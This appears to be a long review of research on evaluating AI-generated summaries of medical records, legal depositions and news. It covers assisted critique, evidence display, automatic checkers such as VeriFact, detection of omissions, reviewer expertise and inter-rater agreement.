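*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of assisted review at OpenAI. The researchers trained a language model to criticize topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. One summary in their dataset described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

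The labelers came from the same group that had written the model's training examples. They read stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, and listed as many faults in each summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt them with a click.

Labelers with this help listed about 50% more faults. When the summary came from a model, the share in which they found any fault rose from 54% to 78%. But a longer list could just mean that they had accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was meant to be hard to spot. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. (The paper rounds this to 50% more often, though the percentages imply about two thirds more. Each has a margin of about five points.)

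The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, close to the 73% for unassisted ones. But with assistance, both valid and invalid critiques became more common, and invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The experiment was a fairly easy test for the model. Checking a text required no expertise and took ten minutes at most. Labelers had instructions to read only as much of the text as they needed, so a careful reviewer might have found more flaws without help. Most of the extra flaws that labelers found with help were minor. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

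### Passages or explanations

Software can also show the reviewer evidence about a statement. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% of the answers were wrong.

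One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and the last saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
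| Correct answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The estimates assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. In that case:

detection rate = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who read explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers. This is hard to see in overall accuracy because the explanation group also rarely rejected correct answers. It would be even harder to see if errors were rarer. If only 3% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would judge 96% of answers correctly and the full-article group 90%, even though the explanation group would still miss about 59% of the errors.

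The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. Saunders and colleagues' model was instead meant to criticize, and it produced criticisms even of good summaries. People who defer to a model that defends every answer miss errors. Deferring to a critic leads to false alarms instead, which are usually less harmful in a medical record.

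People worked faster with passages than with the full article, apparently without a lower detection rate, but they rejected more correct answers. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with 560 people who rated AI answers to general questions. Seeing web search results made people less likely to believe hallucinations, whether the results appeared automatically or people searched for themselves. But only those who searched for themselves also rated correct answers as more accurate than people with no search results did. So reviewers who are shown a few passages should probably also be able to search the rest of the record.

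That matters most for statements that draw on several parts of a source, as many statements in a summary do. When Irons and colleagues looked only at lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

### What makes reviewers defer

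Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied which parts of an AI's help mislead people. Their software at Google DeepMind checked sentences written by Gemini. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers showed different combinations of this output to nine groups of online workers, while a tenth group worked without help. The main results cover 280 sentences to which the software gave low confidence scores.

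Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved the workers' accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the software's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, workers scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no harm.

Workers who also saw the software's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the software was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence score had the same harmful effect, even without the reasoning. One group saw an argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", which neither helped nor misled them.

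With nine kinds of help tested, one modest improvement (*p* = 0.023) could be due to chance, but the pattern fits what Irons and colleagues found. It also supports linking statements to source notes, as Stanford and NYU Langone do, since a link shows the evidence without a recommended decision.

The benefit may not last. In a later round, with more practice, the workers' unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. A hospital that tests a tool on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

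### A prototype for lawyers

A link can't show a reviewer what the summary leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype built to show these omissions. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial, and a transcript can run to hundreds of pages.

The prototype uses a language model to list the facts in the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. It then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer can click a citation to go to the testimony. The prototype can also line up two summaries of the same deposition and highlight the facts that appear in only one.

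The software also checks the summary's citations. One summary valued a life insurance policy at $10 million and cited a passage that gave the amount but didn't mention life insurance. The prototype marked the citation as insufficient, but a lawyer skimming for the number might have accepted it.

Farzi and colleagues demonstrate the prototype on nine public transcripts and report no tests with lawyers. Such a test should include cases where the software is wrong, because the prototype shows verdicts and explanations as well as evidence, and Jain and colleagues found that people tend to defer to that combination.

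### How an automatic checker works

Triage needs software that can judge every statement in a summary. VeriFact, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, developed at Stanford for medical records, works roughly like this:

1. **Split the summary.** A language model rewrites it as short statements. "An X-ray of her right wrist showed no fracture" might become "The patient had an X-ray of her right wrist" and "The X-ray showed no fracture".
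2. **Split the record.** The model does the same to the patient's notes and stores each fact with its date and the type of note it came from.
3. **Find the relevant facts.** For each statement, search software retrieves the facts closest to it in wording and meaning. The best versions retrieved 50.
4. **Compare.** A language model reads the statement and the facts and chooses a verdict. "Supported" means that the record backs the whole statement. "Not Supported" means that the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, as with the right wrist. "Not Addressed" means that the record doesn't mention it, as with the ibuprofen.
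5. **Report.** The software gives a reason for each verdict and the share of the summary in each category.

In one case, an AI summary stated that a 77-year-old man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. He had both septic shock and a breathing tube, so a hurried reviewer could easily have accepted the statement. But according to the nursing notes, staff had inserted the tube for a procedure and removed it soon afterward, and VeriFact marked the statement "Not Supported".

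Each step can go wrong. When the model split up a summary that listed several tests and several conditions they had ruled out, it produced the nonsensical statement that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes. The search may also miss the fact that settles the question. Of the settings the researchers varied, the number of facts retrieved made the most difference. VeriFact treats the record as true, so it measures faithfulness to the record and can approve a mistake that someone copied from an old note.

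### What agreement with clinicians measures

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from hospital summaries for 100 patients, some written by clinicians and some by an AI. Three clinicians labeled each statement, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the best configuration in the published study agreed with the clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

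This doesn't show that VeriFact is better than a clinician. When two clinicians disagree, either may be wrong, so their agreement rate reflects the mistakes of both. Suppose each gives the right yes-or-no verdict 94% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They will agree 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the time. An agreement rate of 88.5% is about what we would expect if each clinician were roughly as accurate as VeriFact.

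Agreement with clinicians also isn't the same as accuracy, because clinicians miss errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are wrong and the clinicians' final labels miss 30 of them. A perfect checker would flag all 100, so 30 of its correct flags would count as false alarms and it would agree with the clinicians 97% of the time. A checker that missed only those same 30 errors would agree with them 100% of the time.

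A majority vote doesn't necessarily solve this. Detection rates in the pediatric trial were 55% for both kinds of error together and 27% for wrongly expanded abbreviations. If three clinicians each worked independently at those rates, the majority would catch about 57% and 18%, respectively. The second figure drops because two of the three have to notice the same error. Clinicians who label every statement for a study are probably more careful, but when at least one of the three marked a statement "Not Supported", they agreed only about a third of the time. That rate is low partly because this group excludes every statement that all three accepted. Even so, the reference labels are least certain for the statements that matter most in a test of error detection.

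VeriFact also did worse on summaries written by clinicians. Its agreement was only about 79% even with the two negative verdicts combined, partly because clinicians had used information that wasn't in the available notes. Chung and colleagues warn that performance could fall in the same way after someone edits an AI draft. So it may make more sense to run the checker before the doctor adds things from memory.

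### Leaving people the doubtful cases

Triage by software is attractive because it is fast. The review *Artificial Authority* describes an AI judge that rated a clinical summary in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

Jain and colleagues tested triage on 1,918 sentences. They ran their software up to 50 times on each one and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or lower, people judged the sentence instead. They judged 280 sentences, about 15% of the total.

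The software alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people working alone was right 80.6%. The combination reached 89.3%, because people did better than the software on the doubtful sentences (71.3% against 60.5%). When people were given search results and quotations, the combined figure rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and from the same pool of workers. In an even later round, triage reached 90.3% without assistance.

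The software's confident mistakes limit what triage can achieve. The published percentages imply that it made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were in the doubtful group and about 125 were among sentences that nobody would have checked. Even if people had judged all 280 doubtful sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. A hospital that used triage would still need to check a sample of the statements that the software confidently approved.

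People could look these facts up on the web, so the percentages may not apply to summaries. A checker for summaries has less to search, but hospital records can be long and contradictory.

### Finding what is missing

VeriFact can't detect omissions. If someone corrected every hallucination in the injured-wrist summary, the software could approve all of it even though the penicillin allergy was still missing.

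Developers can also ask an AI judge whether anything important is missing, but this works badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested it with notes of medical consultations. They took notes they had checked against the transcripts, then removed a fact in 298 cases and added or altered one in 202, so they knew where the errors were without relying on clinicians to find them.

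The test compared eight versions of an ordinary AI judge, which differed in what they checked, how they answered and how many times they ran. Counting ties as half, the judges scored the faulty note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would achieve 50%.

In real use there is no correct twin, so the judge has to decide from one note whether to raise an alarm:

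| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best ordinary judge that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The ordinary yes-or-no judge flagged the most omissions, but also nearly a third of the complete notes. Changing the wording or combining several votes mostly made the judges flag more or fewer of both complete and incomplete notes.

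The remedy is for a model to list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then check whether the note contains each one. In the wrist injury example, this replaces "Is anything missing?" with a question the software can check, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?"

Checking each fact separately mattered more than having the list. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, it achieved only about a third of the improvement. Averaging the separate verdicts also lost information. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, a difference too small to be much use. The researchers got better results by flagging any note that lacked a critical fact.

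With that rule, the method caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. The single prompt caught 58.9%, but it flagged them only with a low score, while the separate checks identified the missing fact. A reviewer can act on "the allergy is missing" in seconds but has to reread the whole note after a low score.

These figures warrant caution. The researchers chose both alarm rules after seeing some of the results. Fox works at Composo, whose AI judge was one of those tested, and the winning approach resembles the way the team built its test. None of the alarm thresholds carried over to real notes from a companion audit of three commercial AI scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own, using notes that people had already checked.

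People could also choose the facts that software looks for. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians list the key facts for a case, and several AI models vote on whether a summary includes each one. The models' verdicts matched the majority of seven physicians more closely than a single expert's did (a kappa of 0.81 against 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The clinicians have to think of the right facts, but they don't have to check each new version of the summary.

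Human reviewers don't seem to share AI critics' weakness at spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of each. Saunders and colleagues' model is less of an exception among AI critics than it may look. Most of its critiques were about missing content, but every summary leaves something out, so naming an omission is much easier than knowing whether it matters. In their experiment, people decided whether the omissions mattered.

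Neither improved method is good enough for reviewers to skip the notes it doesn't flag. Suppose 500 of 1,000 notes lack something important. At the rates in the table, checking the facts separately would flag 123 of these and about 14 of the complete notes, so roughly nine in ten flags would be correct. But 377 of the 863 notes without a flag would lack something important.

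## What the reviewer has to know

As long as software misses so many errors, an organization has to choose a person to read the summary too. Doctors and lawyers have little time to spare, so the organization needs to know which errors only they can find.

A careful lay reader can find many errors by comparing the summary with its source. In the injured woman's case, such a reader can see that "left wrist" has become "right wrist" and that the record never mentions ibuprofen. Names, dates and doses are as easy to compare. Errors like these can make up a large share of the total. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models on reports of procedures to remove clots from arteries in the brain, and about 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side the artery was on.

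Training helps even with simple errors, because trained reviewers know what to be suspicious of. Ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding, so a doctor who read that a clinic had given ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin would wonder why and would probably look it up. A lay reader has no reason to doubt the sentence about ibuprofen more than any other, so has to check them all with equal care.

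### Four kinds of knowledge

Some errors are hard to see even when the reviewer has the source open. To catch them, a reviewer may need to know the field's vocabulary, its local shorthand, which inferences professionals accept, and what a good summary should contain.

Doctors label segments of the brain's arteries with codes such as M1, A1 and P2, and about 31% of the hallucinations in the clot study concerned which vessel the procedure had reopened. A lay reader can search a report for "A1", but if the report uses the equivalent phrase "first segment of the anterior cerebral artery", the search will fail and the reader will flag a correct statement. Reviewers who don't know the vocabulary therefore raise false alarms as well as miss errors. Annotators working with Bao and colleagues similarly had trouble with many passages about sport because they didn't know European sports terms, and the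 team removed those passages.

Shorthand is harder to look up than vocabulary because its meaning depends on who wrote it. In Chinese radiology reports, "Ca" can stand for cancer, according to *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). In a list of blood tests, it would normally mean calcium. A reviewer who knows how the department writes can usually tell which is meant. But people with the right training can still miss these errors, as in the pediatric trial, where clinicians left most wrongly expanded abbreviations in place.

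Every summary involves inference, and professionals accept only some inferences. A doctor would accept "takes a blood thinner" for a patient on warfarin. In an example from *AgenticSum* (2026), a model described a lymph node as "representing metastatic involvement", meaning that cancer had spread to it, when the record described the node as potentially benign and the lab results weren't back. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that models inferred that symptoms had resolved or that patients weren't taking their medicine. A cough may disappear from a record because it has resolved or because nobody asked about it.

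A lay reader could flag everything that the source doesn't state outright. That would catch the lymph node, but also many harmless rewordings, which an expert would have to sort. *MedVAL* (2025) instead instructs physicians to record an error only if it affects clinical understanding, decisions or safety, which someone without medical training can't judge.

Catching omissions depends most on knowing what a summary should include. A lay reader can check whether the summary includes a fact, but often can't judge whether the fact is important. If the wrist summary had left out the warfarin, a lay reader might have thought this omission no worse than leaving out the daughter. A doctor would know that the next clinician needs to know about the warfarin before prescribing a painkiller or operating.

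An expert may also notice gaps in the record itself. When someone on warfarin falls, doctors want to know whether they hit their head, because the drug makes bleeding in the skull more likely. The woman's record doesn't include whether she hit hers. A faithful summary would leave this out too, so comparing the summary with the record wouldn't reveal the gap.

### A right dose with a wrong reason

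In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven doctors working in English general practice wrote 70 realistic patient records, each covering ten consultations over at least two years. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarized every record in about 100 words. Three doctors who had not previously seen the record or the summaries then rated both summaries, with the full record available.

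One of GPT-4's summaries mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". A rater objected that "the dose was increased because the patient tolerated 500mg MR Metformin", and that the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet.

The dose really had gone up, so a reviewer who looked only for an increase would have found it and moved on. To see that the reason was wrong, the rater had to do several things:

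- **Understand the terms.** Metformin is a diabetes drug, "MR" means that the tablet releases it slowly, and "control" refers to blood sugar.
- **Know the usual practice.** Doctors often start metformin at a low dose to avoid upsetting the stomach and raise it once the patient is used to it. An increase doesn't mean that the disease is getting worse.
- **Know what would count as evidence.** The usual test is HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A claim of worsening control needs a new, higher result.
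- **Read more than one entry.** The entry for the increase should give the reason, but the rater also had to make sure that no new HbA1c result appeared elsewhere.

A careful lay reader might have caught this error if the entry stated the reason plainly. But they could also have accepted the summary's version, because a higher dose sounds like bad news and an old high test result would seem to confirm it. The rater knew a more ordinary explanation. A doctor misled by the summary into thinking that control is worsening might add a second drug the patient doesn't need.

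The seven doctors who rated the summaries had agreed in a workshop on how to write the records, so they knew one another's conventions better than a doctor reading notes from an unfamiliar practice would. They reported 11 errors in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors' summaries. Nobody had a full list of the errors, so these numbers don't show how many the raters missed. The raters also guessed correctly about 90% of the time whether a summary came from a doctor or an AI, which may have affected how carefully they looked for errors.

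### Experts who flag different sentences

Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues hired two doctors to check summaries of medical articles, two attorneys for legislative bills and two linguistics experts for news in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024). GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, both now old, had each summarized 50 documents of each kind.

The experts flagged about 13% of the sentences in the news summaries, 11% in the legal ones and 4% in the medical ones. In news, the models more often added material that wasn't in the article. In law and medicine, they typically misrepresented a concept that was in the source, an error that a reader who doesn't know the field's vocabulary would struggle to see.

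Comparing the two doctors makes the low medical figure less reassuring. They gave the same verdict on 93% of sentences, but mainly because both accepted nearly everything. Corrected for chance, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.11, compared with 0.17 for the attorneys and 0.65 for the linguists. If the two doctors flagged equally often, these figures imply that each flagged about 16 of roughly 400 sentences, and that they both flagged only two or three of the same ones.

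Either many of the flags were false alarms, or each doctor missed most of what the other found, in which case the true error rate would be above 4%. The numbers are too small to conclude much more. Because no lay readers did the same task, the study can't show how much a medical degree or legal training helped.

About half of the annotators who worked with Bao and colleagues had published research on hallucination, yet their agreement was sometimes poor until they discussed the cases. Some had probably overlooked things that they recognized once a colleague pointed them out.

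### What one procedure misses

Readers can miss subtle errors even when spotting them takes no special training. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, mostly less than a page long, and had GPT and Claude models write 96 summaries of them. In one story, a man turns down a woman's advances because he is married, and his husband then insults her. In the summary, the same man does both, a mistake anyone can see once they know it is there.

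The researchers checked every summary in three ways. In the first, three freelancers from the hiring site Upwork judged each sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and settled their disagreements by discussion. In the third, three other freelancers read a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4 before they judged the summary. After combining the results and removing false alarms from the third method, the researchers found at least one error in 60 of the 96 summaries.

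| Procedure | Agreement between reviewers | Faulty summaries found |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 0.85 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| Researchers, with discussion | 0.27 | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| Freelancers, with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.23 | 50 of 60 (83%) |

The group that agreed most found the fewest faulty summaries. The gap in agreement is partly due to reviewers tending to agree more often on single sentences than on whole summaries. Even so, researchers would normally consider labels with an agreement of 0.85 reliable, and these labels missed two fifths of the faulty summaries. The true share missed may be higher, since the 60 faulty summaries include only those in which at least one procedure found an error.

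GPT-4's suggestions helped the freelancers find more errors, but also led them to reject about 15 summaries that were fine. In one case, GPT-4 flagged as wrong a statement that a character was the victim of a curse. The freelancers accepted the objection, which sounded clever because the curse had been aimed at her father, but she suffered from it too.

The study also contains a well-known warning about crowd workers. In an early test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, judged 97% of the summaries faithful, while Upwork freelancers judged 64% faithful. The Mechanical Turk result comes from one labor market in 2024 and is a poor guide to how well lay readers would do today, especially since the freelancers weren't specialists in the stories either and did much better.

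### Crowd workers with AI help

The best-known evidence in favor of crowd workers comes from Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*. They also recruited people through Mechanical Turk, but required a perfect score on an English test and rejected work that failed hidden attention checks. Three workers judged each of 8,133 sentences from summaries of news, meetings, medical articles and six other kinds of text.

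To help the workers, software highlighted the 30% of source sentences closest in meaning to the summary sentence they were checking. They also saw a verdict from Claude 2.1 and the reason for it. Their agreement on meeting summaries reached 0.65, compared with 0.40 for linguists in an earlier project on the same kind of text.

This is a good result for people without special training, and it suggests that good tools and careful recruitment can make up for some lack of expertise. But the comparison is uneven, because the linguists judged different summaries and did not have Claude's verdicts. They were also experts in language, not in the subjects of the meetings, so the result is little evidence of whether crowd workers can replace a doctor or a lawyer. Even with AI help, the workers agreed least on medical articles (0.42).

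Agreement also doesn't show that the workers found the errors. Three workers who accepted every verdict from Claude would agree perfectly and miss everything that Claude missed. In Lee and colleagues' test of the tools, agreement was 0.28 with highlighting alone, 0.55 when workers also saw Claude's verdicts, and 0.63 when they saw its reasons. The extra agreement could mean that the workers understood the text better, or that they were all following the same advice.

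Lee and colleagues reply that the workers didn't accept the verdicts blindly. They overruled 19.3% of the errors that Claude flagged and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it had cleared. Across all 24,399 judgments, the workers agreed with Claude 96% of the time, which is to be expected because most sentences were probably fine. But about three quarters of the workers' own error verdicts were on sentences that Claude had already flagged, and there is no independent list of errors to show how many both missed. The attention checks don't settle the question, because they used random sentences unrelated to the source. A worker could reject those and still overlook a wrong reason for a dose increase.

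The task setup can also raise agreement between annotators. For *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries of long fiction, two annotators' agreement reached 0.90 when they could compare each faulty summary with a clean one, which a reviewer at work does not have.

### The same errors, different readers

A direct test would give experts and lay readers the same texts with known errors. Zhou and colleagues did this with radiology reports, though the reports came from radiologists at a Chinese hospital and not from an AI. Two people from each of four groups read 100 reports containing 120 real errors, mixed with 100 reports that had none. These are the average shares of errors that each group found:

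| Readers | All errors | Omissions | Wrong locations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 75% | 93% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 72% | 88% | 1% |
| Non-radiologists | 66% | 59% | 88% | 13% |
| Non-physicians | 38% | 20% | 48% | 17% |

The radiologists found about twice as many errors as the non-physicians and raised far fewer false alarms. The gap was widest for omissions, as expected if readers need to know what a report should contain. Wrong locations, such as left for right, were easier to find, and non-radiologists did as well on them as junior radiologists. One of the two non-physicians found 72% of these errors and the other only 24%, so with two readers per group, the averages depend heavily on who took part.

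The test probably overstates how much training helps someone check a summary. Zhou and colleagues left out errors that a reader could confirm only by looking at the scan again, so the readers had to notice that something in the text didn't make sense. A lay reader who has the source document can compare the summary with it without knowing whether a statement is medically plausible. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on AI-written summaries, with the source available and with errors that call for each kind of knowledge, so the size of the expert's advantage in that task is still a guess.

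Seniority made no clear difference in this study. The junior radiologists' lead of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 reports, compared with 80.0% for attending radiologists and residents. Experience may help, but it seems to matter much less than having trained in the field at all.

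### Knowing a field and knowing how to check

People who know a lot about medicine can still be poor at finding errors in medical text. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had 20 people look for errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The medical professionals found 12% of the errors, students training for medical professions 22% and AI researchers 37%. Other medical experts decided which of the disputed passages contained errors. When fact-checkers decided instead, the figures were almost the same (11%, 23% and 35%).

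A likely reason is that the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. Looking things up may have mattered more than medical training. However, the groups didn't all read the same passages, and each had only six to eight members. They were also checking factual accuracy without a source document to compare against, so the percentages don't apply directly to summaries. Still, the result is another reason for doctors to open the record when reviewing a summary.

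Experts also differ in what they think to check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers. One noticed that an answer treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible, which an outsider would probably have missed. All ten compared answers with the papers, but only one set out to check the citations, although that takes no special knowledge. Reviewers may also have checked for different things in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), where specialists tried to pick out the summary a colleague had written. They succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts, and only those who succeeded mentioned correctness or AI mistakes among their reasons. The others may have judged mainly focus and completeness.

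Acting on a problem is also a separate skill from noticing it, and a reviewer who doubts a sentence in a medical summary but leaves it in doesn't help the patient. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, but they rarely changed their own ratings in response, whether the AI was right or wrong.

A job title is weak evidence that someone will review well, and self-described expertise is weaker still. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Those who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for students recruited locally. A hospital could learn more by giving candidate reviewers a few dozen summaries with known errors, including wrong numbers, wrong reasons and missing facts, and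 counting how many each person finds.

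## Whether reviewers agree on what is an error

Before a hospital can test its reviewers on summaries with known errors, it has to decide what counts as an error. Nobody would dispute that "right wrist" is an error in the injured woman's summary. But one doctor might delete the remark that warfarin slows clotting because the record doesn't say so, while another might keep it as a helpful explanation. Both doctors have read the record carefully and know what warfarin does, but they disagree about whether a summary may include correct information that isn't in the record.

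### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of summaries on which two reviewers give the same verdict. That share can be high just because both approve nearly everything, so researchers correct it for chance. One common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of reviewers:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

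As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Suppose two reviewers check two batches of 20 summaries, one with few errors and one with many:

| | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both report an error | 2 | 8 |
| Only one reports an error | 4 | 4 |
| Neither reports an error | 14 | 8 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Alpha | 0.39 | 0.61 |

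In the first batch, the reviewers gave 40 verdicts, 8 "error" and 32 "no error". Two of these verdicts picked at random would differ with a probability of 2 × 8/40 × 32/39, or 0.33. The reviewers differed on 4 of the 20 summaries, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.33 = 0.39. They differed on just as many in the second batch, but alpha is higher there because two verdicts picked at random would have differed more often.

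Reviewers of computer-written text often fall short of 0.67, a commonly recommended minimum score for agreement between reviewers. Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, cite a typical range of 0.3 to 0.5. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, three people looking for errors in AI-rewritten notes reached 0.64.

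### Additions and misreadings

Liu and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 100 summaries for DeFacto, the collection of corrected news summaries. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.56 on whether a summary contained an extrinsic error (an addition) and only 0.19 on whether it contained an intrinsic error (a misreading).

Intrinsic errors were rarer in DeFacto, which tends to lower alpha, but their rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. If the 100 summaries had the same mix of errors as the full collection, the alphas imply that two workers disagreed on extrinsic errors in about 22% of summaries and on intrinsic errors in 28%. When one worker reported an extrinsic error, a second did too about 82% of the time, compared with about 37% for intrinsic errors.

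A reviewer can often tell whether a summary has added something by searching the source for it. A misreading is harder to judge because its words usually appear in the source, so the reviewer has to decide what the source meant. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a news story about golf. Players hit five holes-in-one in a day, which equaled a record, and Camilo Villegas hit two of them. A summary credited Villegas with tying the record by scoring two. The article mentions both the record and his two shots, so a reader could easily accept the sentence. Of the four people who judged it for *FaithBench*, the collection of hard test cases, two called it questionable and one called it harmless.

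Some of the disagreement in DeFacto was probably about how to categorize errors. By the same calculation, workers disagreed about whether a summary had any error in only about 20% of cases, so they must sometimes have agreed that a summary was wrong but put the error in different categories. Even specialists can find the categories awkward. Ding and colleagues label the sentence about Villegas "fabricated", although it garbles facts that are in the article.

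### Near-perfect agreement

Salvi and colleagues report that the two physicians who checked medical summaries for PERCS agreed with an alpha of 0.992 on 420 sentences, so the physicians must have differed on only a few labels.

Their preparation probably explains much of this. Besides the practice rounds, they had an example of each type of error, such as reporting a dose of 5 mg as 50 mg. The rule on general medical knowledge removed one of the most common reasons for disagreement. Each source was also a research abstract, which is short enough to reread when checking each sentence.

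Other pairs of doctors with the same guidelines may not reach 0.992, because these two had also learned each other's habits in the practice rounds. A third physician who had only read the rules might have agreed with them less. The two could also have agreed on a bad rule. In PERCS, the lay readers who later rated the corrected summaries had a perfect alpha of 1.0 for faithfulness, but their average score was 5.0 out of 5. If everyone gives the top score, we can't tell from the ratings whether they would agree about a bad summary.

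Discussion also raised agreement among the annotators in Bao and colleagues' *FaithBench*, but they talked after giving their first verdicts. They were free to keep those verdicts, so the final labels are probably better than the first ones. The final alpha, though, measures how well they resolved their differences. A hospital whose reviewers work alone should expect agreement closer to that of the first round, which was sometimes no better than chance.

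Reviewers can agree closely when the question is narrow. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested whether an interpreter's known mistakes had carried over into AI-written notes. The raters didn't have to find the errors or decide whether they mattered, and they agreed in 39 of 40 cases.

### The disputed middle

*FaithBench* has three labels for suspected hallucinations. "Benign" covers acceptable additions, like the remark about warfarin. "Unwanted" covers clear errors, such as the right wrist and the ibuprofen. "Questionable" covers cases that some people would call errors and others would not.

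The injured woman's summary also contains a questionable statement, that she fell "at home". The record shows only that she slipped on a kitchen floor. It was probably her own kitchen, and many reviewers would accept the inference, but a reviewer assessing whether her home is safe might not.

Wording that shifts the emphasis is even harder to classify. The record reads, "The wrist is swollen and sore, but she can move all her fingers." A summary could reverse the order to "She can move all her fingers, but the wrist is swollen and sore." The facts are the same, but the record sounds reassuring, while the summary sounds like a reason to look again.

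Agreement falls when benign or questionable cases get their own labels. Among the *FaithBench* annotators, alpha was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It was 0.68 when "benign" was added as a third category and 0.58 when "questionable" was added instead. Model rankings also depend on which kinds of hallucination are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations counted, but came seventh when all three kinds did.

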